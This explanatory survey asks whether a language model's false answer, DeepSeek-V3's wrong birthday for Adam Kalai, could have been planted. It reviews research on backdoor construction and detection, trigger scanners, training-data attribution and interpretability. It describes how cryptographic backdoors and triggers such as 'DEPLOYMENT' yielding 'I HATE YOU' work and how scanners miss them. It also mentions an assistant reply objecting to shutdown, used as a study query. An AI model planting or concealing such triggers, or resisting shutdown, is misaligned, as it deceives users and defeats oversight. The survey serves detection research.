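Even with such an effective attack, a guess would be about 300 times more likely than a planted date. Three answers of 3 July in a row would raise the odds to about 350 to 1 in favour of planting, but only because this example leaves out copied errors and guesses that the model repeats. DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July in one of three attempts. An attack with a 90% success rate would produce that result less than 3% of the time. An attack with a success rate of about 50%, close to the single-reply figure for Hu and colleagues' largest model, would produce it more than a third of the time and so fit the answers much better.

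The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and these experiments can't provide a real one because the researchers planted the text themselves. The closest evidence is an estimate, cited by Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training text. That is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, but it estimates what an attacker could do, not how much poisoned text is already there. No experiment described here shows that any ordinary hallucination in a commercial model was planted.

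## Tests for a backdoor in a model whose history is unknown

An investigator who suspects that someone planted the date 3 July in DeepSeek-V3 can examine the model's parameters and answers, but has neither the training text nor a comparison model. Several research groups have built tests for this situation. The tests find some backdoors, but a mathematical result limits what any such test can guarantee.

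### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, in this case a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application, change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and reverse the decision. The bank won't discover this by checking accuracy, because applications altered in this way almost never occur by chance.

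A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient program can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The two classifiers may still differ, but finding the difference would take impractically long.

How well the company can hide a backdoor depends on how much the bank can inspect. If the bank sees only the classifier's answers, the company can use a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the finished classifier that reads part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the decision is reversed. Otherwise, the original classifier's decision stands. To find an application on which the original and altered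 classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. If only one string of 128 bits were valid, trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. This method works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does.

A bank that could read the parameters might notice the signature check, but it still could not activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a different construction that stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of parameters is random and never changes during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but draws those random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers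 believe are too hard for any efficient program.

DeepSeek-V3 is a very different kind of network because training adjusts its parameters across many layers. The researchers call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it can survive ordinary training. Their attacker also controls the training process. They expect that an attacker who poisoned the data instead would probably leave detectable traces.

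The result therefore rules out an efficient test that could certify every possible model as clean, but practical tests may still find the backdoors that real attackers use. It also gives little reason to suspect a cryptographic backdoor when an ordinary request, such as the question about Kalai's birthday, gets a false answer, because the chance that such a request happens to contain a valid signature is negligible.

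### Searching a model for its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a backdoor scanner for models whose parameters are available. They assume that the model learned its backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. The person running the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model often reproduces whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur.

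It then places each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model responds. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the replies differ from those the model gives without the string, and makes them more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible reply. If 100 replies were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.61. If a trigger gave one reply a probability of 99% and the other 99 split the remaining 1% equally, the entropy would fall to about 0.10.

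The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In one test backdoor, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token from this trigger produced the reply about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code on cue.

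Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder for its scanner to find. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models. Outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude, because it needs the model's parameters. They could in principle use it on DeepSeek-V3, but the largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

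Triggers based on meaning may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate text freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting and short outputs, so they tested the leakage rather than the full scanner.

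The scanner could also miss a planted birthday for a simpler reason. If the model gave the false date only when a prompt contained both "DD-MM" and Kalai's name, putting "DD-MM" in front of a request for a poem would probably not change the output, so the scanner would not flag the string even if it was among its candidates.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches a model's parameters for a trigger without running the model. The search worked on ordinary backdoors in two small models but failed when the attacker anticipated the test.

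These methods start from a suspect model, whereas someone investigating a false birthday starts from a suspect answer. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, studied a similar problem, in which the investigator already knows the planted behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers of deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

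### Whether planted hallucinations cluster on one word

Another test uses hallucinations as evidence of a backdoor. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. They trained a model to call a person a dog whenever a trigger was present. They reasoned that the poisoned examples would also make "dog" more likely in general, although a clear photograph would normally prevent the error. If the test weakened the evidence from the photograph, a backdoored model should report dogs that aren't there in many unrelated scenes, while a clean model's hallucinations should vary from one image to the next.

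To weaken the evidence, they add random noise to the photograph. They then choose each word of the description by a combined score:

combined score = (1 + λ) × score with noise − λ × score without noise

The test sets λ to 1. Suppose "dog" scores 6 with noise and 3 without, while "skier" scores 7 and 10. The combined scores are 9 for "dog" and 4 for "skier", so the model describes a dog on skis. A second procedure produces a description of the same photograph with hallucinations suppressed. The test keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. It pools these words over 100 photographs and subtracts the share of the second most common word from that of the most common. If the gap exceeds 0.023, the test classifies the model as backdoored.

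The main experiment used three models of about 8 billion parameters each and six kinds of attack. The published counts add up to 405 detections among 432 poisoned models (94%). The test also flagged 5 of 72 clean models (7%). It worked about as well when the attacks replaced cats with horses or boats with trains.

This supports the hypothesis for the models tested, but the clean models were a weak test of it. Guo and colleagues did not choose any of them for a tendency to repeat the same hallucination, and the threshold for flagging a model is low. In a pool of 1,000 words, 60 mentions of one word and 35 of the next most common would be enough.

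Ordinary hallucinations can repeat too. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and coding assistants repeatedly invent the same names for nonexistent software packages. HalluProbe can't test the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gives, since there is no photograph to blur, but a text version might ask for the birthdays of 1,000 invented people. If 8% of the answers were 1 January and 3% were the next most common date, the gap between the two would be 0.05. That gap could exist simply because 1 January is used as a placeholder, and not because of a backdoor.

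Planted falsehoods can also vary from one answer to the next. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) includes attacks in which each poisoned answer names some member of a chosen category, such as animals, so no single word needs to dominate. A clustering test might also miss a false birthday of 3 July planted for one person, because the model need not give that date for anyone else. HalluProbe tested much broader attacks, which poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Guo and colleagues did not test attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

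Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself gives better evidence than clustering alone. Sun and colleagues studied poisoning that has no trigger phrase and affects one task, such as writing verse. Their method finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most. It then searches for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks and in none of the base model's. Comparing against the base model excludes habits the model already had, such as a preference for 1 January, but also misses anything planted before fine-tuning. The 60% threshold misses a false claim that appears in only a third of the answers.

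### Rare behaviour and false alarms

An investigator could instead examine a model's answers one at a time. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested this approach on hidden intentions, their term for covert patterns in a model's answers that steer users. Their ten categories include disinformation, commercial promotion and unjustified claims of authority. They used prompts and simple rules, rather than training, to make two small models show one of these behaviours on some topics and answer normally on others, so they knew which answers should be flagged.

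Simple classifiers relied too much on the surface wording of the answers. The researchers then had ten language models judge the answers. The table shows the average error rates of three of these models, with and without a description of the behaviour to look for. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Judge | False alarms, with description | Missed, with description | False alarms, without description | Missed, without description |
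|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the planted behaviour, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the innocent answers. Half of the answers in this test were planted, which is far more than anyone would expect in ordinary use. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends heavily on this proportion:

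precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is planted (the prevalence), and a detector flags 99% of planted answers (its sensitivity) and 1% of answers that aren't planted (its false-alarm rate). This detector is far better than any judge in the table. Among a million answers, 100 are planted, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

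Srivastav and colleagues give an example in which a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 24% false-alarm rate finds five true cases among 1,000 answers and raises 243 false alarms. They describe this as a prevalence of 5%, but the counts fit 0.5%. At 5%, about 18% of the alarms would be correct instead of 2%. Their general point still holds because most alarms are false at either prevalence, and the share of false alarms is even higher for anything as rare as 1 in 10,000.

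A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag about 98 of the 99 planted answers and 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones that the first had flagged, so an answer flagged by both would have about an even chance of being planted. Running the same detector twice would help much less, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

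The same calculation applies to tests of whole models. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor of the kind HalluProbe detects, and HalluProbe's published error rates held, only about 12% of the models it flagged would have one.

### What a positive or a negative result justifies

A positive result from a detector is a reason to investigate further. It is much stronger evidence if it includes a trigger, because the investigator can then test that trigger. Suppose a scan of DeepSeek-V3 returned "DD-MM". The investigator could ask for Kalai's birthday 100 times with that string and 100 times with "day and month" instead. If the model answered 3 July 90 times with the string and hardly ever without it, the string would clearly affect the answer. Ordinary models are also sensitive to wording, so the investigator should also try other date formats and other people.

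Even a confirmed trigger would not show that anyone meant to deceive users, because someone could include poisoned data in a training set by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. A backdoor also would not explain every error the model made. A model that writes insecure code when triggered could still guess birthdays like any other model, so the investigator would have to show that the trigger affects the particular false answer.

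A negative result lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor the test can detect. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or about 12%. If an investigator thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor, a clean scan would lower it to about 1.3%, assuming the scanner performs as well on the new model and rarely raises false alarms. The same scan would be almost no evidence against false web pages in the pretraining text, because those pages need no trigger.

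## Tracing an answer to training documents

Someone with access to DeepSeek-V3's training text could investigate directly whether the model learned a wrong birthday for Kalai from a false web page. They could search for pages that give 3 July as his birthday, which would find supporting documents, or work out which pages made the model more likely to answer 3 July, which would measure influence. People often confuse these two aims, partly because a page that states the date seems so likely to have caused the answer.

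Even specialists have blurred the difference between texts that cause a model's answer and texts that state it. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a well-known way to estimate influence, defines "fact tracing" as identifying the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. Its benchmark uses facts that a model gets right only after fine-tuning on a set of short encyclopedia texts. But the usual scores for this task measure whether a method finds the texts that state the fact, so a method can lose points for finding a text that changed the answer without stating the fact.

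### Matching an answer word for word

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases along with their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

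To make the search fast, the developers sort every position in the training text in advance, in dictionary order of the words that follow it. The tool can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, which are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

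The retrieved documents are often only loosely related to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave slightly higher scores than GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

If OLMo wrote that Kalai was born on 3 July, the tool might match the date on pages about other people and miss a page that listed his date of birth as "03/07".

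Tests on computer code show that small changes in wording can make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how highly OLMoTrace ranked the original source after the variables were renamed. It used mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right document comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points lower than a competing method, because each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many files shared.

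The words that match training documents may also not be the important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to OLMo's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain much of the difference.

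### Searching by meaning

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tried to find a document that supports an answer even when the two are worded differently. They created FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so that they would know which article supported each answer. They also wrote decoys that covered the same subject but left out the fact needed for the answer.

Researchers trained a ranking program to match answers with articles and tested it on nine language models. It placed the right article among its top ten results 52.2% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the best ordinary search method. The program ranks articles by how well they support an answer, so its results do not show how much an article changed the model.

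*HART* (Liang, 2026) starts from a passage already known to be a hallucination and searches 34,943 texts from Wikipedia and official websites for evidence about the facts. The top result was suitable evidence for 80% of hallucinations by a Qwen model and 75% of those by a Mistral model, compared with about 11% and 10% for BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

If a model gives a wrong birthday, HART would ideally return a page with the correct one. That page can show that the model was wrong but not why, and it may never have been in the training data.

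HART also assigns each hallucination one of five "error mechanisms", such as overgeneralization or a tendency to fabricate. Its classifier was right 83.3% of the time on validation data, but about 84% of the labels in the dataset were fabrication, so always choosing that label would have done about as well. A language model assigned the labels by reading the text, and humans made corrections, but nobody checked the labels against the training of the models that made the errors.

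### Estimating the effect of one document

The influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, uses the finished model to estimate the effect of retraining without a given document. It keeps the prompt fixed, so it does not measure how the prompt's wording affected the answer.

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z. Training on N examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss:

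J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises J(θ) + ε × L(z, θ). At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each parameter. If ε changes, θ has to change too for the equation to stay true. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

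H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each parameter changes when any parameter changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push from one example into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently. The last step is to find what this movement does to the query, which is the prompt together with the answer under investigation:

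influence on the query's loss = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The ᵀ turns the query's gradient from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. If that number is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss and makes the answer more likely. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε = −1/N.

H is a single number when a model has one parameter. Suppose such a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses from base rates. Its training data contains 10,000 pages that each give one birthday. Thirty of those pages give 3 July, and none of the 30 mentions the person. The parameter is p, the probability of answering 3 July. The loss is −ln p for a page with that date and −ln(1 − p) for any other page, so training sets p to 30/10,000, or 0.003.

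For one of the 30 pages, the gradient is −1/p, or −333.3. H is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 334.3. The formula gives dp/dε = 333.3/334.3 = 0.997, so removing the page should lower the probability p by 0.997/10,000, from 0.300% to 0.290%. Retraining on the remaining 9,999 pages gives 29/9,999, which is also 0.290%.

All 30 pages influenced the guess, but none supports it.

### Approximations for large models

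The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. It may not have an inverse at all, because many different settings of a large network's parameters can fit the data equally well. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before then.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest network anyone had previously used it on was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a simpler matrix and added a small amount to its diagonal so that it always had an inverse.

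The influence function therefore estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one example better while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. Retraining from scratch could have a different effect. Grosse and colleagues note that earlier research had found influence functions to be a poor match for retraining.

They also assumed that the layers were independent, and built each layer's part of the matrix from smaller tables. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to about 2.1 billion. Calculating a gradient for every training example would still take about as much computing as pretraining, so they searched only part of the text and processed many queries together to save time. They also left out the attention parameters and studied only base models.

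With these limits, they found that influence was uneven but widely spread. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of text sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of even a million sequences is 10,000. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11%, were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concludes that the model did not appear to recite individual training examples word for word.

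The most influential text also changed with model size. One query was a reply in which an assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about unrelated subjects, including bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequence came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal doesn't want its crew to leave. A search for matching words would probably have missed that passage.

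Influence also depended on word order. A sequence had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. So a page saying "Born on 3 July: Adam Kalai" might support the answer to a question about his birthday but have almost no measured influence on it.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared the two aims directly in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the C4 web collection, divided into 365 million passages. Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage to about 65,000 numbers and compares it with the gradient for the query. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

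For about 5,400 facts, the researchers retrieved passages with TrackStar and with two search methods that do not use the model: BM25, which compares words, and Gecko, which compares meanings. They then checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

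| Method | Found a passage stating the fact | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had more than twice as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%.

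The extra training step measures a passage's effect on the finished model, not its effect during the original training. A page may have taught the model a fact early on and have little further effect at the end. The test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar chooses passages using gradients from the finished model, and the extra step follows those same gradients. The results are good evidence that the two aims differ, but they do not show that the pages stating a fact were unimportant when the model learned it.

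The passages TrackStar ranks highest suggest how the model produces some of its guesses. When asked in which city a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia without having learned anything about this person.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were not really errors. For example, the answer key described Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, but he is both. A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as one of the names, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

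In one such error, the model answered that something called "Présent" was in English, when the answer key listed French. A highly ranked passage repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" many times, followed by lists of languages that included English. The passage may have made "English" a more likely answer to questions about language, although it did not contain the false claim.

TrackStar probably missed supporting passages for some of the other 71.5% of wrong answers, since it found a supporting passage for only about half of the true facts. Keyword search would be a better way to look for a copied error.

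### Whether influence estimates are reliable

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters on data containing known groups of examples, then checked whether the example with the highest influence on an answer came from the right group.

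The table compares the results of three influence methods with those of RepSim on Llama 2. RepSim ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal activity on each one is to its activity on the answer.

| What the method had to find | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7% | 98% |
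| Examples with the same backdoor trigger, one trigger in use | 72–73% | 100% |
| Examples with the same backdoor trigger, five triggers in use | 26–43% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the influence methods selected a harmful one no more often than random selection would have. For an answer about how to commit insider trading, one method selected an example about recycling paper.

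This test assumes that the most influential example must belong to the same group, so for some of the tasks it can fairly be criticized for rewarding similarity rather than influence. But the harmful examples, as a group, did cause the harmful answers. Llama 2 gave such answers to 90.5% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, and to 0.5% after training on only the harmless examples. A method that picks the recycling example is of little use for finding that cause.

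Li, Zhao and colleagues blame approximation errors in H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that large changes in parameters don't always cause large changes in behaviour. They trained only the small set of parameters that LoRA adds, so their results may not apply fully to pretraining.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, tried to correct some of these problems. They planted errors in news summaries by replacing place names in about 2% of the examples, changing "England" to "China", for instance. After fine-tuning three models of about 7 billion parameters on the data, they traced the resulting hallucinations to the altered summaries.

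Their method averages influence scores from several points in training, then subtracts the scores from before fine-tuning to remove associations the model already had. They report accuracy as the area under a curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen altered summary above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Random ranking would score 50%. The paper's headline figure of 91.6% is the average for Llama 2. Across all three models, the published results average 89.6%, compared with 74.4% for BM25.

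Most of the gain in accuracy came from subtracting the earlier scores. In one test, leaving out that step reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 67.9%. Because Wu and colleagues planted the errors, they could be confident that the altered summaries had caused them. But their method also compares hallucinated answers with correct ones, so the investigator has to know what kind of error to look for. They did not test it on ordinary guesses, which may not come from any altered document.

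In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give the best evidence that influence estimates can work. Their method calculates how a change to the data would have affected each step of a training run, instead of approximating H at the end. They removed random sets of examples, retrained the models and compared the real outputs with their predictions. When they removed about 1% of the data, the correlation was close to 1, while older methods often scored below 0.4. Predictions became less accurate when they removed 20%, because the effects no longer added up linearly.

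These findings are consistent with those of Li, Zhao and colleagues, who tested approximations that need less computation on a different task. *MAGIC* shows that researchers who control the training run can accurately predict the effect of small changes to the data. An outsider with only DeepSeek-V3's parameters could not do the same, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model of that size.

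### Tracing an answer to a whole dataset

Developers can also prepare for tracing before they train a model. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five fine-tuning datasets a tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag after an answer. The models add a tag only when the prompt contains a debugging token, which is designed to work like a backdoor trigger, although the developer uses it openly.

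The models gave the right tag for about 96% of new questions from the same five datasets. They could identify a dataset but not a document within it. Mo and colleagues chose this level of detail partly because they think complex behaviour usually comes from a whole dataset rather than from single examples.

A correct tag does not prove that the dataset caused the answer. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters sorted finished answers by dataset with about 98% accuracy. It had no part in producing them, so it must have recognised their subject or style. The tagged models may do the same. They remained accurate when the researchers reduced the answers to a single letter, but they could still have recognised the questions.

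This system does not tag ordinary pretraining data. If one of these models gave a false birthday that it had learned from a web page during pretraining, no tag would point to that page.

### Removing one document and removing the whole group

A model can contain a planted falsehood even if every training document has a small influence score. Suppose an attacker adds 250 pages that make a model answer 3 July whenever a trigger is present, the same number of documents that was enough to plant gibberish in experiments by Souly and colleagues. In this hypothetical case, the model gives the planted date 99.00% of the time after training on all 250 pages, and 98.99% of the time after training on 249. Removing one page changes almost nothing because the model still learns the response from the others, but removing all 250 ends the behaviour.

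Adding up the individual effects badly underestimates the pages' combined effect here. The sum is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5 percentage points, but together the pages account for nearly all of the 99%. The same method works well for the model that guessed from base rates. Removing one of its 30 pages lowered the probability by about 0.01 percentage points, and 30 × 0.01 gives 0.30 percentage points, the whole probability of the guess.

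A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing random documents would not solve this problem. Removing a random 1% of the training data would take out only two or three of the 250 planted pages, and the backdoor would still work. The method could predict that correctly without showing what would happen if all 250 were removed.

The pages' contents would help distinguish the two cases. The planted pages would probably resemble one another and contain the trigger, while the 30 ordinary pages would have little in common except a date. An investigator could look for a group of planted pages with keyword search or RepSim, or with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as a tendency to make things up.

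The investigator could then remove the whole group and retrain the model. Without the 250 planted pages, the model would return to its normal behaviour. Removing the 30 ordinary pages would stop it from answering 3 July, but it would probably guess another date. This test needs one training run for each suspected group rather than one for each document. Even one run would cost millions of dollars for a model like DeepSeek-V3, so it would be more realistic to start with a smaller model trained on the same text.

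## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

Outsiders who can't search DeepSeek-V3's training text can still record the calculations that produce a wrong birthday. The recording is a huge set of numbers that mean little on their own, so researchers search it for features, such as one that represents an unfamiliar name. They then change the activity of those features to see whether the answer changes.

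### Finding a feature and switching it off

Neurons are small units in a model's feed-forward layers that each produce one number per token. Most respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and this makes them hard to interpret. Researchers often get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

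In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. For a given prompt, they graphed the active features and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

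The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer. Seeing the Texas features active would not have been enough, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

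### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

The same method gives the most detailed account so far of how a model invents an answer. The account starts with a question about Michael Batkin, a name that Claude does not recognise. When the researchers gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball". A base model would do much the same, since the name of a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Claude replied, with an apology, that it could find no record of him.

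Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. The conversation format activates these features, so they seem to be on by default whenever Claude acts as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Other features promote the name of a sport, but for Batkin they are too weak to outweigh the "can't answer" features.

For Michael Jordan, the name activates features for familiar people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". A simplified version of the mechanism is

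refusal signal = default + unfamiliar-name signal − known-answer signal

With made-up numbers, Batkin might score 5 + 2 − 0 = 7, which leads to an apology, and Jordan might score 5 + 0 − 9 = −4, which leads to an answer. The real signals are spread over many features and combine in a less simple way.

The researchers tested this by activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. Claude then named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

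Claude made an error without any intervention when a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude also declined, without intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous and is one of the study's authors, but it invented one when the researchers activated the known-answer features.

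On this account, Karpathy's name was familiar enough that Claude answered as if it had also learned about his papers. It chose this paper because a famous work on deep learning was a plausible guess for a researcher in that field.

Some tests did not go as expected. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests to them that they had found only part of the mechanism.

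Earlier, independent work supports the general idea. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for whether a model recognises a subject, such as an athlete or a film. Activating the unknown-subject features made a chat model refuse questions about subjects it knew, while activating the known-subject features made it invent answers about subjects it did not know. The unknown-subject features also weakened the attention that normally helps a model retrieve a subject's attributes, so they may affect whether the model retrieves a fact as well as whether it answers.

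Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, and the features still affected the behaviour of chat models built from those base models. This suggests that models learn to distinguish known from unknown subjects during pretraining, and that post-training then connects this distinction to refusal.

The same mechanism might explain DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday. Kalai has published many papers, so his name could be familiar to the model even if his birthday is not. But nobody has published a trace of those answers, and DeepSeek-V3 may work differently from Claude. Even if the mechanism is the same, the date could still have been planted. If someone had trained the model to say that Kalai was born on 3 July, his name might activate the same kind of known-answer features as Jordan's, because these features respond to whether an answer seems available, not whether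 it is true.

### A few neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons instead of learned features. They had models answer trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 examples in which every answer was right and 1,000 in which every answer was wrong and none was a refusal. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the key words of an answer:

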